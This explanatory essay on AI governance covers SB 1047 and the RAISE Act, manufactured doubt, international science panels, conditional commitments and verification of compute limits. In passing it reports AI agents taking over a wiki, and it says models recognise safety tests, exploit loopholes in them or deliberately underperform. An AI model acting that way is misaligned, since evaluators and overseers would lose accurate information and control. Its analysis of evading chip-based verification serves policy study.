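In Ding's model, a laboratory's warnings always make people safer if its only benefit from them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. It would not accept the drawbacks of publishing a warning that did not reduce that risk. This is no longer guaranteed if warnings also bring publicity. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased AI model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Even if he was right about the motive, the warning could have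 been accurate, and by Ding's reasoning it could also have increased the danger.

In the model's example with a gain of 4, adding a confidential way to warn defenders cuts from 61% to 8% the chance that a public warning speeds up the rival. It also makes the overall reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Still, OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough, which makes Anthropic's explanation for its redactions plausible. But hiding capabilities also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to slow down.

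### What people said about SB 1047

Claims about AI laws are easier to check than claims about AI models, because anyone can read a bill. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which in its final form covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or similar harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

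That June, the start-up investor Y Combinator had warned in an open letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". At the time, the bill did require developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have been guilty of it. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August.

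The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a stronger argument in *Fortune*, that the bill would "shackle open-source development", meaning the release of models that anyone can download and modify. She also objected to a requirement for a "kill switch". The final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, so they could comply. But they also had to take reasonable care over some modified versions. Because people who download a model can often remove its safeguards, a company that wanted to release a powerful model openly had good reason to worry about being sued.

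Wiener made the bill sound milder than it was. He said it asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. Several companies had promised such testing. But the bill would also have required annual outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue developers, and the companies had not promised to accept either.

Each side also had polls showing the public agreed with it. A YouGov poll commissioned by a supporter of the bill found 78% of American voters in favour, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% of respondents in favour. The Chamber's question included a warning that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although few small start-ups spend $100 million training a model.

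Nobody can say exactly how much each side spent on SB 1047. California makes organisations report what they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each bill.

### A campaign about something else

Campaign spending is easier to trace. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's total was about six times that donation, but neither figure covers the whole 2026 campaign.

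One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. The group said that laws like it would "open the door for China to win" the race for AI leadership. Nobody can check that forecast by reading the law, but the text does show what developers would have to do. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

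The group also complained that different state laws would create a patchwork of rules. That would be a real burden for a company that operates in all 50 states. But the objection to this law became weaker in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's rules.

The campaign's early advertising against Bores, however, focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company that has worked for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work. One of Leading the Future's backers, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. An industry can therefore try to defeat a legislator without disputing any evidence about AI, and other legislators may still learn that regulating AI is politically risky. Better information about AI would not counter such advertising.

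### Do their private views match?

Critics say opponents of regulation spread doubt to protect their profits. Opponents reply that safety groups exaggerate the danger to gain funding and influence, and that leading companies do so to impress investors or burden smaller rivals. Both sides have a motive to do what they are accused of, so motive alone can't settle either accusation. The test for manufactured doubt is more useful. It compares what people say in public with what they know in private, and it can also expose manufactured alarm.

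The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a superstition. His firm would lose money under strict regulation, but there seems to be no publicly known document showing that he or his partners privately took the danger seriously, so there is no good evidence that his doubt is insincere. The claim about jail is different, because anyone who had looked up perjury in California law would have known it was misleading.

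OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although Altman had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These positions can be consistent, since a person can fear a danger and dislike a particular law against it, and OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. The company's apparent silence for months about its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki is harder to excuse, because withholding evidence can mislead people even when a company says nothing false.

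Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an unusually good test case because METR saw both the public and the private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

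The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out much of its uncertainty. This omission was far milder than ExxonMobil's dismissal of climate models whose forecasts its managers had seen. It still mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

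This is also evidence against the accusation that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, because a company that wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish the less alarming version. But it concerns only one claim, and we can infer little from it about how Anthropic describes other risks, such as extinction.

Some early warnings were too pessimistic. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company was being cautious about something new, not claiming a danger it didn't believe in. But people who remember such episodes have some reason to discount later warnings.

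A private email, later made public through a lawsuit, suggests that some of the alarm is sincere. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman had no AI product to advertise, so marketing can't explain his concern. The email also shows how someone can worry about a technology and still decide to race to build it.

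Cigarette companies denied a danger that they acknowledged in their own files, whereas several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. Mowshowitz notes that when METR's assessment surprised so many readers, people with inside information had already been saying loudly that the situation was grim. A leaked memo showing that an AI executive feared a disaster would therefore reveal little, and would be much less damaging than one showing that she privately thought the danger was negligible.

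The usual test still applies to specific claims, such as a claim that a particular model is safe to use inside the company. California's SB 53, a narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and protects employees who report serious dangers. Congress could go further by subpoenaing Anthropic, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. This could let legislators see the evidence that METR had to leave out.

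## What could give rivals enough common ground to act?

The Chinese government couldn't subpoena Anthropic's evidence as Congress could, and would have little reason to accept Congress's account of it. Rivals need a way to act together without having to believe each other. They could appoint scientists from many countries to assess the evidence. They could also agree on a precaution for different reasons, promise to act if a future test gives a certain result, or inspect each other's computers.

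### Two scientific panels

A scientific panel addresses the problem of people starting from different facts. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for one on advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit to rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

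Suppose a government thinks a danger is 20% likely to be real. The disaster would cost 100, precautions would prevent it at a cost of 10, and research will settle the question in a year. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the disaster may strike before the research is finished; otherwise, the government can still take precautions once the research confirms the danger. If a real danger has a 20% chance of striking within the year, waiting costs 5.6 on average, less than the 10 for acting now, so the government should wait. If that chance is 50%, waiting costs 11 on average, so it should act now. Two governments can therefore agree on how likely the danger is to be real and still disagree about waiting, because one expects the disaster sooner.

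More than 100 experts with differing views of AI contributed to the second edition. Sayash Kapoor helped write it. Arvind Narayanan advised, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the writers had full control of the content. They recommended no policies. A main finding was that safety testing had become less reliable because models more often recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them.

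More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the European Union, nominated advisers. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

The United Nations created a second panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity to record what scientists agree on, what they dispute and what they don't know. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, for terms starting in February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The panel nonetheless includes two American and two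 Chinese scientists.

In July, the panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. It could not yet say how much AI raises the risk that a private group will cause a pandemic, or how well existing rules and voluntary commitments work. These gaps matter because the nature of a danger and the likely effect of a response are among the facts negotiators most need to agree on.

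The panel is also not allowed to consider military uses of AI, which are a large part of what the American and Chinese governments fear from each other. Governments discussed the panel's findings in Geneva that month, at what Brookings describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states.

Both panels may be too slow. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, by the time a yearly report is replaced, the newest models would handle tasks about three to eight times as long as the models it describes could. The UN panel plans to publish a full report in 2027 and shorter briefs between reports, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement.

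### What the climate panel achieved

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done similar work since 1988. Its first report, in 1990, gave negotiators a scientific basis for the climate convention of 1992. After its 2018 report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, many governments set targets for net-zero emissions. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990, and we don't know what they would have been without the panel. Governments acted much faster after the joint assessment that preceded the ozone treaty, but the remedy was also far cheaper.

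Governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line, which makes it harder, but not impossible, for them to dismiss the science later. They approved the summary of the 1.5°C report in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" the report. This process also lets governments remove what they dislike. While approving a summary in 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report.

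According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the central difficulty for the UN panel is that governments accept bodies that respond to their priorities, while scientific credibility depends on being free to publish what governments would rather not hear. Both AI panels control their own text, which helps their credibility. But a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved, and the United States has withheld its support from both panels.

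### When the consensus is wrong

A panel that pushes scientists towards agreement could also spread a mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this risk in models published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one whose success rate they don't know. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her beliefs. If everyone gives up on the new treatment, nobody collects more evidence about it. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on an answer faster than groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others, but they were wrong more often.

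Suppose the old treatment works for 50% of patients and the new one for 60%. In a ten-patient trial, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about 17% of the time, which makes it look worse than the old one. If everybody reads that trial and stops testing the new treatment, the field loses a better treatment. If three teams each finish a ten-patient trial before hearing from the others, all three will get such a misleading result only about 0.5% of the time.

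Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of 1,180 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that the effect appears only when the question is hard because there are few researchers, the samples are small or the two options are nearly equal. Many questions about AI risk are hard in this way. But the more reliable groups in Zollman's models also take longer to reach the right answer, which is a serious problem if the danger may arrive within a few years. Governments can reduce the harm from this delay by acting on the majority view while paying for research into the minority one.

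A panel can also report its disagreements. In 2007, the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood it too poorly, so readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. In 2021, the panel projected a likely rise of up to about a metre if emissions were very high, and added that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres. A city planning a sea wall needs to know that nearly two metres is possible, even if most scientists doubt it will happen.

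The AI panels have begun to report their disagreements. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some thought severe dangers were decades away, and others that they might be only a few years away. When the UN panel's members took office, Britain urged them to publish their procedure for handling differences of opinion. The panel's first report carries a notice that no member necessarily endorses every point, so readers learn that members disagree but not what they disagree about.

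Publishing dissent carries a risk, because people who want to manufacture doubt can quote the dissenters and leave out the majority. A panel could make this harder by stating how many members hold the minority view, why they hold it and what evidence would change their minds. If dissenters can't name any such evidence, readers have less reason to delay action.

### The same rule for different reasons

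People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the facts. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on a particular decision or rule but would justify it differently. For example, residents of a street may all vote for a lower speed limit, although one worries about children, another about noise and a third about the price of her house. If they had to settle on a reason first, they might never vote.

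Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in 2021. Researchers who worried about present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worried about much more powerful future systems often saw each other as a distraction. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could cooperate on selected policies for different reasons. For instance, outside evaluators could check AI systems for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

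Rival states can also agree on a safeguard without agreeing on every risk it addresses. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They didn't have to agree on whether AI might escape human control, because each had other reasons not to want a machine starting a nuclear war. However, they gave up little by agreeing to this, and neither can check that the other is keeping the promise.

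Agreements of this kind work best for precautions that require little sacrifice or have several benefits. A long pause in frontier development would require a substantial sacrifice, and someone who sees little danger of catastrophe will find few other reasons to accept it. People who want a pause therefore still have to persuade her about the danger. Leaving the reasons out of an agreement can also lead to disputes later. Two parties may both accept a rule that developers must report "serious incidents", one thinking of cyberattacks and the other of models that resist shutdown. They will start to disagree when a model does something that only one of them considers serious.

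Some new tools look for statements that opposing groups can accept. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI system that drafts a joint statement from people's written opinions, then revises it based on their criticisms. In trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

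Crowd-sourced fact-checking on the social network X lets users write notes to correct misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposting fell by almost half after a note appeared. But most proposed notes never appear, partly because the two sides seldom approve of the same one. This evidence also comes from members of the public with little at stake. The worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023 understood each other well and still barely converged.

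### Promises that depend on a test

A worried person and a sceptic can both accept a promise that depends on a future test, because they expect different results. Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, a developer might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model without safeguards that prevent this.

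Companies have adopted this approach more readily than governments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks contain such promises. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is encouraging evidence that conditional promises can change behaviour and that companies can agree to treat inconclusive tests as a reason for caution. But adding safeguards is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

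*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal by Scholefield and colleagues for a conditional treaty between states. Under such a treaty, much of the parties' disagreement would move to the test for whether the conditions have been met.

Suppose a rule takes effect if a model completes a dangerous task in more than half of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would escape the rule in about 24% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 40% would trigger it in about 13%. The side that disliked the result could plausibly call it bad luck. Running 200 attempts would reduce both errors to well under 1%, so this part of the dispute is easy to resolve.

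Repeating a test won't settle whether it measures the right thing. A model may have seen the answers during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. It may also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, because a model often does better with more time, better tools and better instructions. A developer could honestly report that its model failed while a rival's experts got the same model to succeed. The nuclear negotiators had a similar problem in 1960, when their proposed limit on underground tests would have allowed explosions of very different sizes in Nevada and the Soviet Union.

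The parties can settle some of this before anyone knows the results by agreeing on who will run the tests, how much effort the testers must make, and what happens if the result is unclear. That last question is another dispute about the burden of proof.

Nobody has yet agreed on such terms for all developers. The United Nations panel found that companies set their own thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under a treaty, a dispute like that could lead one government to accuse another of cheating.

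### Counting chips

Verification addresses the fear that a rival will break an agreement, and it can partly make up for disagreement about the danger. Most verification proposals focus on AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements. They divide the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. They think the other two tasks are technically feasible, because inspectors could shut down a suspicious data centre and governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

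A data centre's size can be measured by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match its computing power. A facility equal to 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. One researcher trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found all those above ten megawatts in the sample but missed every smaller one.

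That single study is the basis for the estimate that inspectors can reliably find facilities above 10,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment will make a facility harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help, since the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

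How much a hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals set a maximum amount of computation for training a model, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, a hidden site would reach those limits after roughly:

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
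|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

To break a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a cheat would need a site large enough that inspectors had a good chance of finding it, whereas a site that looks like a supermarket from above would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴. But a high limit becomes less useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in under 11 months. A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers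 spread across continents.

### Who makes the meter?

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit that use and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature.

| Readiness in 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available now | Inspecting data centres, measuring their electricity use, checking cloud companies' records |
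| Available soon | Keeping a register of chips, locating them by how long their signals take to reach known servers |
| Needs research and development | Chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |

Some available methods have been tested only under easy conditions. Software can identify AI training from a data centre's electricity and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the counters would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, advanced chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

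A country also has to trust the counter. If American engineers design it, Chinese officials will suspect a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own security processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. The two sides could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching someone who had tampered with 1,000 devices, and would almost certainly catch someone who had tampered with 10,000. This protects well against secret large-scale training but poorly against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model.

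Human inspectors could start sooner, but they might learn commercial or military secrets, just as Soviet leaders feared that seismic inspectors would spy. The cryptographic methods are supposed to solve this by proving that a developer kept to a limit without revealing the model. Even perfect monitoring of chips would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore explores how to check limits on the research itself, which is likely to be harder because people can develop new ideas without large, visible facilities.

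Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen to a country caught cheating. They are more confident about the simple measure of switching off any hardware that inspectors can't adequately monitor. It is much easier to confirm that a chip is off than to find out what it is computing. With the tools available in 2026, governments could probably verify a shutdown of the largest known data centres better than a limit on what those data centres train. But they would give up far more in a shutdown, so they would have to be much more worried about AI before they accepted it.
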